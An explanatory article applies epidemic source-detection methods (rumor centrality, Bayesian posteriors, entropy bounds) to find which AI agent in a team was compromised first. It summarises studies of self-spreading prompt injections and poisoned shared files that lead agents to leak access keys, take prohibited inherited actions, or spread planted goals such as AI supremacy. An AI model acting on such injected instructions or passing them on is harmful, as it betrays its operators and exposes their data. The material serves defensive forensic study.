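# Finding the agent where a compromise began in a network of AI agents

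## What does it mean to find the agent where a compromise began?

Source detection means working out where something that spreads through a network started, using the traces it left. Epidemiologists know it as the search for patient zero. *Contagion Source Detection in Epidemic and Infodemic Outbreaks* (Tan and Yu, 2023) traces the problem back to John Snow, who mapped cholera deaths in London in 1854 to find the water pump behind them. Mathematical work on the problem is much more recent. *Rumors in a Network* (Shah and Zaman, 2010) examines how often one can identify the person who started a rumour, given only a map of who talks to whom and a list of who has heard it. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are language models that use tools, keep a memory and act over many steps. These agents increasingly work in teams, and a malicious instruction that reaches one of them can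 spread to the others through ordinary messages.

Suppose five agents, A to E, are arranged in a row and write software together. Each exchanges messages only with the agents next to it. An engineer finds B, C and D all following an instruction to copy access keys into a public file. Nobody at the company wrote that instruction, and A and E are working normally. The task is to work out which of the three was compromised first, without timestamps or saved messages.

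The case is invented, but Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built something close to it in *Mind Viruses*. They ran teams of six coding agents for 30 turns each, planted a self-spreading goal in one agent's standing instructions, and allowed that agent only to send direct messages. The other agents took up even a harmful goal with some underlying models but not with others. The researchers knew where each outbreak began because they had started it, whereas the engineer has to infer it.

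### Source, relay and entry point

A network's topology is the pattern of links between its agents, which determines which agents can influence which. Because links may run only one way, *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a defence for teams of agents, represents the network as a directed graph, in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the first can send the second messages. The direction of the links can be enough to identify the source. If messages in the row of five travelled only from A towards E, B would have to be the source, because A is clean and nothing could have reached B from C or D.

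An agent is compromised when it acts on an instruction or goal that came from neither its operators nor its legitimate task. Researchers draw this line in different places. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, a judge model labels an agent compromised if it shows any sign of following the injected text, even in part. An agent that ignores or flags the text counts as clean. Papadopoulos and colleagues use a much stricter standard. Their judge reads the agent's final memory file and scores it from 0 to 3 for how clearly it advocates the planted goal, and only a 3 counts as infected. A partly persuaded agent could be compromised by one standard and clean by the other, so the choice of standard changes the list of suspects before any inference starts.

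The source is the first agent in the network that the compromise reached and the one from which it spread. A relay is an agent that was compromised by another agent and passes the compromise on. The entry point is whatever brought the compromise in from outside, such as a web page, file, tool output or user message. If B read a poisoned web page and then wrote to C, which wrote to D, the page is the entry point, B is the source and C is a relay. Taking down the page leaves C and D compromised, and resetting B does not stop the page from compromising the next agent that reads it.

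Finding the source is nearly mechanical when a complete record of the run exists, but the engineer doesn't have one. With such a record, Yan and colleagues treat each agent in each round as a separate point, mark the harmful points, connect them by the messages that passed between them, and take as sources the harmful points with no harmful predecessor.

### Who the source is not

The first agent caught is often not the one where the compromise began. Epidemiologists call the first case reported the index case and the first person infected the primary case. In May 2016, Irish health authorities learned that an adult who had recently flown in from Budapest had measles. The outbreak had 40 confirmed cases. *A national measles outbreak in Ireland linked to a single imported case* (Barrett, Cotter and colleagues, 2018) describes how contact tracing led to a child who had infected the adult on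 the flight. A hospital had treated the child for a fever and rash without testing for measles, but the laboratory later found measles in a throat swab taken to look for influenza.

Mistakes of this kind distort an investigator's later conclusions. In *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 among children and staff in German daycare centres*, Loss, Wurm and colleagues (2022) reconstructed outbreaks in 30 daycare groups and found convincing evidence in four of them that somebody other than the index case had been infected first. When they calculated transmission from index cases, children appeared to infect 4.2% of their close contacts and adults 17.3%. When they calculated it from primary cases, the people infected first, the figures were 11.2% and 7.0%. The uncertainty around all four numbers is large, but the change made children, rather than adults, appear to infect a larger share of their contacts,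 mostly because of two daycare groups with many infections.

Activity and connections are similarly misleading. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried an arrangement in which the planted agent could write to only one colleague, which could write to all the others. When the goal did get through, the most central agent was the colleague that relayed it, while the source had only one link. Message counts are a poor guide too, because in other runs agents that had started out clean went on debating the planted topic among themselves. Activity and connections measure how much an agent spreads, or could spread, and an agent compromised late can still spread a great deal.

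Finally, the source can be confused with the agent whose error decided the outcome. Failure attribution aims to identify that agent. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned a failed task into a successful one. Suppose the team's software fails because A, which nobody compromised, got a formula wrong. Correcting A's step would save the task, so A made the decisive error, even though the compromise may have begun at B. If the software works but the access keys leak anyway, the compromise still has a source, but there is no decisive error to find because the task has not failed.

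### Reasoning backwards

*Source Detection in Complex Networks* (Zhan, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, treats source detection as an inverse problem. A source and a model of spread produce a history of who infected whom and when. A recording process keeps only part of that history, and the investigator reasons back from that part to the source. Separating spread from recording is useful because an investigation can go wrong at either stage. The investigator may have the wrong idea of how compromises spread, or the right idea but a record that is missing the informative part.

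The simplest model of spread is the susceptible-infected (SI) model. Every agent is either susceptible or compromised, and a compromised agent stays compromised and passes the compromise along each of its links after a random delay. Shah and Zaman give all links independent delays with the same exponential distribution. Under this distribution, the time already elapsed doesn't affect how much longer a transmission is likely to take, so at any moment every link from a compromised agent to a susceptible one is equally likely to carry the next transmission.

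Sattarov and Choi (2025) point out in *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks* that the SI model has no recovery, which is a limitation for diseases that people get over. Agents can also recover, such as when an operator wipes the text a model is working from. In the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, a recovered agent is immune. In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, it can be compromised again, for example by rereading a poisoned file. Under SI, the engineer can rule out A as the source because it is clean, but under SIR or SIS, A might have started the compromise, passed the instruction to B, and been wiped overnight.

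The engineer has a snapshot, a record of which agents are compromised at one moment, without times or order. The likelihood of a suspect is the probability of that snapshot if the suspect were the source. If B is the source under SI, its links lead to A and C, so C is compromised next with probability 1/2. The next agent is then either A or D, so D follows with probability 1/2. The likelihood of B is therefore 1/4, and by symmetry so is that of D. From C, two orders produce the same snapshot, C-B-D and C-D-B, each with probability 1/4, so the likelihood of C is 1/2. The following table gives the results of this calculation for every agent and every possible set of three.

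| Source | A, B, C compromised | B, C, D compromised | C, D, E compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| D | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The maximum likelihood estimate is the suspect with the largest number in the column that matches the engineer's observation, which here is C. The middle agent is not always the most likely source. In the left-hand column, where A, B and C are compromised, the most likely source is A, at the end of the row, because a compromise that starts there can spread in only one direction. The number of possible orders of infection, called rumor centrality, is 1, 2 and 1 for the three suspects in both cases. Counting orders ranks the suspects correctly only when the orders are equally probable, which is not the case near the end of the row.

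Likelihood leaves out whatever the engineer knew beforehand. That belongs in the prior, the probability given to each agent before looking at the snapshot. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$P(s \mid Q) = \frac{P(Q \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(Q \mid s')\,P(s')}$$

Here $s$ is a suspect, $Q$ is the evidence, and the left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the suspect given the evidence. If all five agents are equally likely at the outset, the posterior for B, C and D is 25%, 50% and 25%. Now suppose that B is the only agent that browses the web, and the engineer thinks it is three times as likely as any other agent to be the starting point. The posterior becomes 50%, 33% and 17%. The maximum a posteriori estimate, the suspect with the highest posterior, is now B, but the maximum likelihood estimate is still C. When the prior is even, the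 two estimates are the same, and maximum likelihood makes the fewest errors of any method, as Shah and Zaman note. With an uneven prior, the maximum a posteriori estimate makes the fewest errors, provided the prior and the model are right.

All of this depends on how "compromised" is defined. Suppose B only partly follows the instruction and a strict judge labels it clean. The snapshot then contains only C and D, each with a 50% chance of being the origin under an even prior, and B, which previously had a 25% chance, is no longer a suspect.

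Larger networks have far too many possible histories to list by hand. In *Identification of Patient Zero in Static and Temporal Networks*, Antulov-Fantulin, Lančić and colleagues (2014) instead simulated between a million and a hundred million SIR outbreaks from each suspect on a grid of 900 nodes, and counted how many reproduced the observed snapshot exactly. If all suspects are equally likely beforehand, a suspect's share of all the matches is its posterior probability of being the source. The results depended heavily on how contagious the process was. The posterior was spread thinly over many suspects when an infected node had a probability below 0.2 per step of infecting a given neighbour, but was usually concentrated on a few when that probability was above 0.7.

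### When the evidence cannot separate the suspects

A source is identifiable when different candidate sources would produce different distributions of evidence. No two rows in the table are the same, so all five agents are identifiable from a snapshot of three. But identifiability is a property of the whole set-up, and a single outbreak can still be compatible with several suspects, which is why the engineer looking at B, C and D is only 50% sure of C. If the same unknown agent kept starting independent outbreaks, the frequencies of the different snapshots would approach the proportions in its row, and the engineer could eventually identify it.

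The table also helps distinguish errors caused by a bad method from errors caused by bad evidence. If each of the five agents is the source equally often, naming the most likely suspect is right in 50% of outbreaks. It is always right when the source is A or E, right half the time when it is C, and never right when it is B or D. Naming the middle of the three compromised agents is right in only 40% of outbreaks. A better method can recover those ten percentage points, but no method can be right in more than 50% of outbreaks using snapshots like these.

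Suppose next that the engineer arrives late and finds all five agents compromised. Under SI, every source eventually leads to this snapshot, so the rows become identical and the source is no longer identifiable. Antulov-Fantulin and colleagues found in simulations that different sources left almost identical snapshots once an outbreak had filled a small grid.

The source can also be unidentifiable because the wrong thing was recorded. Zhan and colleagues give an example with three nodes in a row, where transmission along a link always takes one unit of time, the start time is known, and the only record is when the infection reached the middle node. An infection starting at either end arrives at time 1, so neither more precise clocks nor a better algorithm would help. Recording which neighbour the infection came from would identify the source.

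### Measuring the doubt that remains

A posterior over hundreds of agents is hard to take in, and one usual summary is its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_s P(s \mid Q)\,\ln P(s \mid Q),$$

which is zero when one suspect has all the probability and largest when all suspects are equal. Zhan and colleagues convert it into an effective number of candidates, $\exp(H)$. Sixteen equally likely suspects have an entropy of $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$ and an effective number of 16. If one of them holds half the probability and the other fifteen share the rest, the effective number drops to about 7.7. For the engineer's 25%, 50% and 25% it is 2.8, barely better than three suspects with nothing to choose between them.

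A list of suspects only as long as the effective number may leave out the source. In the example where the number is 7.7, excluding any of the sixteen agents carries some risk of excluding the source. The effective number can also be small without any evidence. An engineer who starts out 95% sure that the source is B, and spreads the rest over the other four agents, has an effective number of 1.3 before reading any logs.

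To isolate what the evidence contributes, one takes the average drop in entropy from prior to posterior, called the mutual information $I$. Fano's inequality turns it into a limit on every possible method. With $M$ equally likely suspects, the probability $P_e$ of naming the wrong one satisfies

$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{I + \ln 2}{\ln M}.$$

The arithmetic is easier in bits, where one bit is $\ln 2$, the information in a fair yes-or-no answer. Sixteen suspects amount to four bits of uncertainty. If the evidence supplies two bits on average, the error rate is at least $1 - (2 + 1)/4$, or 25%, whatever the algorithm, so no tool can reach 90% accuracy on that evidence. Reaching 90% takes at least 2.6 bits.

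Fano's inequality gives only a lower bound on the error rate, and the real rate can be much higher. Evidence that always narrowed sixteen suspects to four equally likely ones would also supply two bits, but the best possible guess would be wrong 75% of the time. In the row of five agents, a snapshot of three supplies about 0.9 of the 2.3 bits needed to identify the origin. The inequality implies an error rate of at least 18%, while the actual rate in the table is 50%.

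## Does a compromise spread between AI agents as epidemic models assume?

Every likelihood in the example of the five agents came from the SI model. If compromises spread in some other way, the arithmetic can be flawless and still point to the wrong agent. The theorems on finding sources, beginning with those of Shah and Zaman, mostly share the same assumptions:

- The compromise starts at one agent.
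- It spreads only along links that the investigator knows about.
- Each link has its own random delay, independent of the others.
- All agents are equally susceptible and, once compromised, equally infectious.
- No agent recovers.
- Whatever is spreading stays the same as it spreads.

In 2026 several research groups measured how instructions and goals pass between language-model agents, so we can now check these assumptions. This section covers laboratory measurements. Microsoft's test on a live agent platform appears later, in the discussion of sources that behave like ordinary agents.

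### Steady spread from one agent to the next

A compromise that spreads once tends to keep spreading, as epidemic models assume in part. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with a chain of short meetings. In each meeting, a compromised agent exchanges messages with a clean one, both lose their conversation history, and any newly compromised agent then meets another clean one. The researchers ran the same number of meetings at each hop, so the share that ended in infection estimates the transmission rate at that hop. For four compromises that made agents carry out an action, the average rate dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant.

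The average combines agents with different success rates. Most newly compromised agents (88%) saved the instruction in a file that loads whenever they start, and 55% of their attempts to pass it on succeeded. The rest saved it elsewhere and succeeded only 17% of the time, mostly because they never brought it up. The first agent, which the researchers had compromised directly, succeeded 61% of the time.

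Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted an epidemic model to groups of agents. They gave one agent a random codeword and recorded which agents repeated it. Each group had only five agents and ran for five rounds, with 20 trials per arrangement. In the model, an agent $i$ has a probability $s_i(t)$ of being compromised in round $t$, which changes as follows:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

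The product runs over the agents whose messages $i$ reads. The spread rate $\beta$ is the chance that a compromised agent infects a given reader in one round, and the recovery rate $\delta$ is the chance that a compromised agent recovers.

| Arrangement | Fitted spread rate β | Fitted recovery rate δ |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 |
| Chain with some backward links | 0.85 | 0.020 |
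| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 |

The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely, but this is weak support for source detection. Each fit adjusts two numbers to match four points on an average curve. It also gives all five agents the same starting probability, the average observed after the first round, which discards the location of the source. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to records of actual attacks, the errors were larger. Groups with the same topology also had very different spread rates (0.22 and 0.47 for two stars, 0.59 and 0.985 for two chains), so an investigator can't infer the rate from the topology.

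The fits do suggest that a compromise spreads quickly through small groups. Even at the lowest rate in the table, a clean agent that reads the output of three compromised agents has a $1 - 0.63^3$, or 75%, chance of being compromised in the next round. This is consistent with direct observation. Xie and colleagues planted an error in groups of three or four agents built with six different software frameworks, and with five of the six, every agent ended up adopting the error in every run. Once every agent has adopted it, a snapshot of the group doesn't help find the source.

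### Unequal agents

Agents differ greatly in susceptibility. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,250 trials of a self-spreading attack on five language models. The attack persisted, acted and spread in 84% of trials with the most compliant model and 40% with the most resistant. An agent's instructions also affect its susceptibility. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph warning of self-spreading ideas to the target's standing instructions, infections almost stopped, even after they tried to evolve a compromise that could get past the warning.

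A warning like this can change which agent is the most likely source. Suppose that in the row of five, A carries the warning and is immune. The fact that A is clean is then no longer evidence against B, because B could not have compromised it. The likelihoods of B, C and D change from 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to 1, 3/4 and 1/4. With an even prior, B becomes the most likely source at 50%, and C drops to 37.5%.

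Susceptibility also depends on the content of the compromise. In the coding teams run by Papadopoulos and colleagues, harmless ideologies such as a love of whales generally spread whichever model the agents used. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found a similar difference among personal assistants that never exchange messages. Each assistant serves one person and has a private memory, and a compromise spreads only when one assistant writes a file that another later reads. The researchers planted a poisoned file in each of 36 simulated workplaces and social settings with 3 to 12 assistants. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a mixture of mostly harmless goals compromised at least one assistant in 80% of runs and spread four hops in 24%. Goals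 that would undermine security compromised at least one assistant in 56% of runs and spread four hops in 8%. The kind of goal made much less difference with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where 98% of assistants took up the mostly harmless goals and 91% took up the goals that would undermine security.

Agents may also differ in how infectious they are. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports 12 larger simulations, each with 30 assistants and three poisoned files. Of the 318 assistants that became compromised, 53% infected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. The researchers observed which assistants became compromised and when, but inferred which assistant infected which, generally by attributing each infection to the last file from a compromised assistant that the new victim had read.

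These figures don't establish superspreading, because identical agents would produce nearly the same ones. In an SI outbreak where every agent can reach every other, each new infection is equally likely to come from any agent already compromised. Agents compromised early have more time to infect others, so in a large outbreak about half of the agents infect no others, and the most prolific 20% cause about 65% of transmissions.

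The three largest spreaders are better evidence of real inequality. They infected 19, 16 and 12 assistants directly, whereas the source of a 30-agent outbreak among identical agents would infect about four on average. In each case, more assistants read the spreader's files than any other assistant's in that run. The inequality also depended on the model, as no assistant running GPT-5.6 Luna infected more than three others.

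When some agents spread a compromise faster than others, a busy relay is easy to mistake for the source. Sometimes a busy spreader is also a source, and two of the three largest spreaders were among the assistants that had received a poisoned file at the start. Knowing the spreading rates can help the investigator. Suppose B in the row of five passes things on four times as fast as the others. If B were the source, it would probably have compromised A as well, so B is less likely to be the source if A is clean. The probability for B drops from 25% to 14%, while the probability for D rises to 36%.

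### Shared files as hidden hubs

A diagram of who messages whom can leave out the most important connection. In one of the simulations with 30 assistants running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an assistant wrote a file at step 5 that directly infected 14 others over the next 41 steps. Counting the assistants those 14 went on to infect, the file accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. It remained a hub after its author had stopped doing anything with it.

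In another run, the first assistant to read a poisoned file resisted it, but three others read the same file later and were compromised. The single entry point therefore produced three sources. These three and the assistants downstream of them accounted for 25 of the 28 infections.

Some links exist by accident. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 set-ups for testing agents from public code repositories. In one widely used tool, two supposedly separate test environments shared a network, and the researchers could pass fresh text from one to the other. They supplied the address themselves, so the experiment shows that a path existed but doesn't show whether agents would find it.

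An investigator who doesn't know every link between the agents can rule out the true explanation. Suppose the engineer finds B and D compromised and C clean. If agents never recover, a single source could not have produced this pattern through the known links, so the engineer might conclude that the compromise began independently in two agents. But a single source would be enough if D had read a file written by B and the engineer didn't know about it.

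A shared folder can hide the source even when the investigator knows about the folder. Suppose all five agents communicate only through a folder that they all read equally often. The compromise is then equally likely to reach any clean agent next, wherever it started. If B, C and D are compromised, each is equally likely to be the source, so the best guess is right a third of the time instead of half. The folder's version history could make up for this, because it often records who wrote a file and when.

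### Delays that follow a schedule

The SI model's exponential delays make transmission equally likely at every moment, but agents act when somebody gives them a turn. In the large simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the median time from an assistant's infection to each infection it caused was 10 steps, and half of these intervals fell between 7 and 16 steps. An exponential distribution with the same median would put the middle half between about 4 and 20. The runs ended after 51 to 55 steps, which cut off the longest intervals and may partly explain the difference.

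The schedule also determined which assistants became compromised early. The time of an assistant's first turn had a correlation of 0.96 with the time of its infection. Well-connected assistants became compromised sooner mainly because they had earlier and more frequent turns. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected and 92% of the others eventually became compromised. An early infection may therefore reflect an early turn rather than closeness to the source. Time was measured in simulation steps, so these results don't show how long a real transmission takes.

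Delays are not independent either. When ten agents are waiting to read the same file, a delay in writing it holds up all ten. Repeated exposures also don't each carry the same independent chance of infection. Of the 286 compromised assistants that had not started with a poisoned file, 90% took up the goal after reading their first file that the judge model had labelled infected. One GPT-5.6 Luna assistant read six infected versions and never took it up.

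*AgentWorm* reports a similar result. With the model GLM-5, the first attempt succeeded in 48% of trials, and allowing up to three attempts raised this to only 56%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached roughly 80%, even allowing for failures that were not retried. The 56% figure combines several routes of attack with different success rates, which explains only part of the gap.

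Xie and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly assume that attempts are independent. Such a model gives too much weight to repeated contact. If C has sent D ten messages and D is still clean, the model treats this as strong evidence that C was not compromised during that time, but D may instead be resistant to this particular instruction.

### Recovery, mostly from outside

Compromised agents seldom recover on their own. Zhang and colleagues restarted agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the planted instruction was still there every time. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* showed no measurable forgetting over 15 steps. Recovery usually requires another agent or a person to intervene. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw agents with the warning persuade compromised agents to remove the instruction from their own files, and human operators can reset an agent.

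To see what such clean-ups would do at scale, Zhang and colleagues projected an outbreak among 40,000 agents using the SIS model, in which recovered agents can become compromised again. This is a calculation, not an observed outbreak. It takes the measured success rate $a$, but assumes a uniform network in which each compromised agent contacts $k = 5$ others per cycle, and assumes that a fraction $\gamma$ of compromised agents recovers in each cycle. The share of agents compromised settles at

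$$1 - \frac{-\ln(1-\gamma)}{\ln(1+ka)}.$$

For the most resistant model ($a = 0.40$), if 5% of compromised agents recover per cycle, the compromised share settles at $1 - 0.051/1.099$, or about 95%. If half recover per cycle, it settles between 37% and 58%, depending on the model.

Recovery makes source detection harder in two ways. First, the source may already be clean when the investigator looks. At 5% per cycle, an agent compromised for seven cycles has a 30% chance of having recovered at least once. Second, once the outbreak has settled, the compromised agents are those that nobody has cleaned recently or that have caught it again, so their pattern no longer depends on where the outbreak started. A snapshot with half the agents compromised still looks informative at that point. Under SI, an investigator can recognise a useless snapshot because every agent in it is compromised.

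Some agents look healthy while spreading the compromise. With the model Kimi-K2.5, the attack spread onward in 55% of trials, but the agent carried out the harmful instruction in only 48%. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the commands the attack relied on, the harmful actions stopped, but the attack still spread in 70% of trials, down from 76%. A snapshot based on harmful actions would miss these carriers, and the source could be one of them.

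### Content that changes on the way

Some compromises change a lot as agents pass them on. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed ideologies for up to ten hops and found that some lost their original message without becoming less infectious. A call for AI rights was reduced to a practice of agents treating one another as real. A claim that agents owe their existence to American technology became a remark about the type of computer they run on. An investigator searching for the original wording or belief would find the early agents but miss the later ones, leaving the snapshot of the outbreak incomplete.

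The content can also disappear. In most experiments in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an outside service controlled by the attacker restored the full text in each new file. Without it, compromised assistants left the text out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third, though the later figures come from few files. The copies that survived were largely intact. Zhang and colleagues found that when agents had to write the instruction out again themselves, the wording grew vaguer and 74% of hops succeeded, compared with 86% when they passed on a link and 96% when they passed on a software package.

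Changes to a message as it spreads can help source detection as well as hinder it. If the messages survive, their differences can suggest the order in which they appeared, because a version that has lost a sentence probably came after one that still contains it. Biologists use mutations in a virus in the same way. But the compromises that travel furthest offer the least help of this kind. The action-based compromises in *Mind Viruses* spread steadily largely because agents copied them word for word, and the text of identical copies doesn't reveal their order.

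### When one contact is not enough

The assumption of a single start can fail even when there is only one unsafe idea. Wu and colleagues describe collective loss of control as an epidemic with three processes: an agent goes wrong on its own, others adopt its course of action, and some of them recover. In the simplest version of their model, each compromised agent causes on average

$$R_0 = d\,q$$

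further cases, where $d$ is the number of times it hands its work to another agent before recovering and $q$ is the chance that the recipient adopts the unsafe course. The outbreak can keep growing only if $R_0$ is above 1.

Wu and colleagues measured something close to $q$. They gave agents 20 tasks, either from the start or half-finished, with the previous agent about to do something prohibited. Across four models, agents took the prohibited action in 0–5% of the ordinary tasks and 40–95% of the inherited ones. If the rates on inherited tasks were true adoption rates, an outbreak would need between 1.1 and 2.5 hand-offs per compromised agent. But the researchers wrote the unsafe histories with a modified model, and they did not measure contact rates or recovery, or observe a complete outbreak. The low rate on ordinary tasks is also uncertain, since a model that never failed in 20 tasks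 could still have a failure rate of up to about 14%. With enough agents, several could go wrong independently.

In other cases, no single agent can start the spread. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents whose behaviour they had extracted from four language models. Pairs of agents tried to agree on a word, and the researchers then added agents that always insisted on a different one. In a network of 10,000 agents with strong hubs, these added agents had to make up a median of 3% of the network to overturn the established word if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had few connections.

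Replacing a settled convention is harder than getting one agent to accept an instruction, so these thresholds don't apply to every compromise. Where they do apply, the change has no single source, and the investigator would have to look for a group. Removing any one of the 300 agents at the hubs would make almost no difference.

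## How often can the source be found from a snapshot of who is compromised?

Even if a compromise started at a single agent and spread as the SI model assumes, an investigator with a perfect snapshot will still name the wrong agent much of the time. How often depends largely on the topology. Shah and Zaman gave the first precise answers, for trees, which are networks where exactly one path joins any two agents. The same reasoning gives exact answers for pipelines, chains and hubs, which are closer to how people connect AI agents.

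### Counting the possible orders

Suppose five agents, numbered 1 to 5, are compromised. Agent 1 is linked to agents 2 and 3, and agent 2 is also linked to agents 4 and 5. The snapshot doesn't show the order in which they were compromised, but it rules out many orders. If agent 1 was the source, agent 4 can't have been second, because the compromise had to pass through agent 2. An order is permitted if every agent after the first is linked to an earlier one.

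The likelihood of a suspect is the total probability of the permitted orders that start with it. A link is open if it leads from a compromised agent to a clean one. As before, every open link is equally likely to carry the next transmission, so with four open links each has a probability of 1/4. The probability of an order is the product of these fractions.

Now suppose that the five agents belong to a much larger regular tree of degree $d$, meaning that every agent has $d$ links. The source starts with $d$ open links. Each new infection uses one open link and creates $d-1$ more, so the number of open links rises by $d-2$ whichever agent comes next. With three links per agent, there are 3, 4, 5 and 6 open links before the four new infections, so every permitted order of five agents has probability 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/6, or 1/360. Since all the orders are equally probable, the most likely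 source is the agent with the most permitted orders, and therefore the highest rumor centrality.

There is no need to list the orders to count them. For a suspect $u$ and a compromised tree $G$ of $n$ agents,

$$R(u,G) = \frac{n!}{\prod_{w} T_w^u},$$

where $T_w^u$ is the number of agents in the branch that begins at $w$ and points away from $u$, including $w$ itself. To see why, shuffle the $n$ agents at random. The result is a permitted order if every agent comes before all the others in its own branch. An agent comes first in a branch of $T$ agents with probability $1/T$, and in a tree these events are independent, so multiplying the fractions gives the share of shuffles that are permitted.

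With agent 1 as the source, the branch sizes are 5 for agent 1, 3 for agent 2 and 1 for the others. The formula gives 120/(5 × 3), or 8. The eight orders are 1-2-3-4-5, 1-2-3-5-4, 1-2-4-3-5, 1-2-4-5-3, 1-2-5-3-4, 1-2-5-4-3, 1-3-2-4-5 and 1-3-2-5-4. The other suspects have different counts:

| Suspect | Permitted orders | Posterior with an even prior |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 8 | 29% |
| Agent 2 | 12 | 43% |
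| Agent 3 | 2 | 7% |
| Agent 4 | 3 | 11% |
| Agent 5 | 3 | 11% |

The best guess is agent 2, and it is wrong 57% of the time.

Moving from one suspect to the next along a link multiplies the count by $T/(n-T)$, where $T$ is the number of compromised agents on the far side of the link. From agent 1 to agent 2 the factor is 3/2, which turns 8 into 12. The count rises whenever the far side holds more than half of the compromised agents, so no branch leading from the agent with the highest count, called the rumor center, holds more than half. On a tree, the rumor center also has the smallest total distance to the other agents. A computer can find it in a number of steps proportional to $n$, even though the number of orders grows much faster than $n$.

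### What happens as an outbreak grows

The estimator identifies the source correctly when no branch leading away from the source contains more than half of the compromised agents. The chance of this in a large outbreak depends on how quickly the tree widens.

| Infinite tree | Detection probability in a large outbreak |
|---|---|
| Line (two links per agent) | tends to 0 |
| Regular tree, three links per agent | 0.25 |
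| Regular tree, four links per agent | about 0.273 |
| Regular tree, very many links per agent | tends to 1 − ln 2, about 0.307 |
| Geometric tree (widens slowly, with enough branches at the source) | tends to 1 |

Shah and Zaman's original paper gave the results for the line, for regular trees in which each agent has three links, and for geometric trees. For other regular trees, it showed only that the probability of finding the source stays above zero and can't exceed 1/2. The upper limit holds because once the source has compromised one other agent, the two have identical surroundings, and nothing that happens later can show which came first.

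The general formula came from Shah and Zaman (2011), in *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees*, who compared the outbreak to drawing balls from an urn. Colour the open links in one of the source's branches white and all other open links black. At the start there is one white link and there are $d-1$ black ones. Each infection picks an open link at random and adds, on balance, $d-2$ links of the same colour. A branch that gets ahead early therefore has more open links and tends to stay ahead. Its share of the outbreak settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution. The detection probability is

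$$\alpha_d = d\,I_{1/2}\!\left(\frac{1}{d-2},\,\frac{d-1}{d-2}\right) - (d-1),$$

where $I_{1/2}$ is the probability that the branch's share ends up below one half. With three links per agent, $I_{1/2}$ is 3/4, so each branch has a 1/4 chance of capturing more than half. No two branches can both do so, which means that the chances add up to 3/4 for the three branches, and the source is the rumor center in the remaining quarter of outbreaks.

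Even when the guess is wrong, it usually lands on an agent that became compromised early. For three links per agent, the general result simplifies neatly. In a large outbreak the estimator names the $k$-th agent to become compromised with probability

$$\frac{k}{2^{k+1}}.$$

The named agent is the source in 25% of outbreaks, the second agent compromised in 25%, the third in 19%, the fourth in 12.5% and the fifth in 8%. It is therefore one of the first five in 89% of outbreaks, even after thousands more agents have been compromised. As a result, a short list of suspects can be much more likely to include the source than a single name.

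Shah and Zaman checked whether the pattern holds outside perfect trees. They simulated 10,000 outbreaks of 500 nodes in random networks of 50,000 nodes, with an average of 10 or 20 links per node. The chance of naming a later-infected node as the source fell about as fast as on regular trees with the same number of links per node. These random networks contain loops, but the area around any one node looks like a tree until the outbreak gets large.

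### Why slow growth helps

Detection is hopeless on a line, certain on a slowly widening tree and somewhere in between on a fast-growing one. The results differ because of how evenly the branches grow.

A source on a line has only two branches. It is in the middle only if the branches are equal in size or differ by one agent. If they differ by one, two agents tie for the middle and the estimator picks between them. The branches grow independently and the typical gap between their sizes widens over time, so the chance that the source is in the middle shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$.

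In a geometric tree, the number of agents at distance $r$ from the start of each branch lies between $br^{\alpha}$ and $cr^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above zero. Most of the compromised agents are in the interior, and only those near the outer edge still have open links. Each branch's size depends on many separate delays that largely average out, so its growth is determined mostly by its shape. With three similar branches, each holds about a third of the outbreak, well below half. The theorem requires the source to have more than $c/b + 1$ links. Three are enough if the branches are equally dense, but if some may be twice as dense as others, the source needs four.

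On a regular tree with three or more links per agent, each layer has at least twice as many agents as the one before, so the outermost layer is about as large as all the layers inside it combined. Early chance differences between branches never average out, because a branch that gains a few extra compromised agents at the start also gains more links to uncompromised agents, through which it keeps growing. Agents that delegate to several sub-agents, each of which delegates in turn, form this kind of tree.

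The later paper also relaxes the assumption that delays are exponential, which AI agents clearly violate. On random trees that expand, the detection probability stays above zero for a wide range of delay distributions. On geometric trees it still tends to 1, as long as very long delays are sufficiently rare. Agents that take turns on a schedule therefore don't by themselves make the source impossible to find. The proofs still require each link's delay to be independent of the others, which shared files can prevent.

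### Pipelines, chains and fully connected groups

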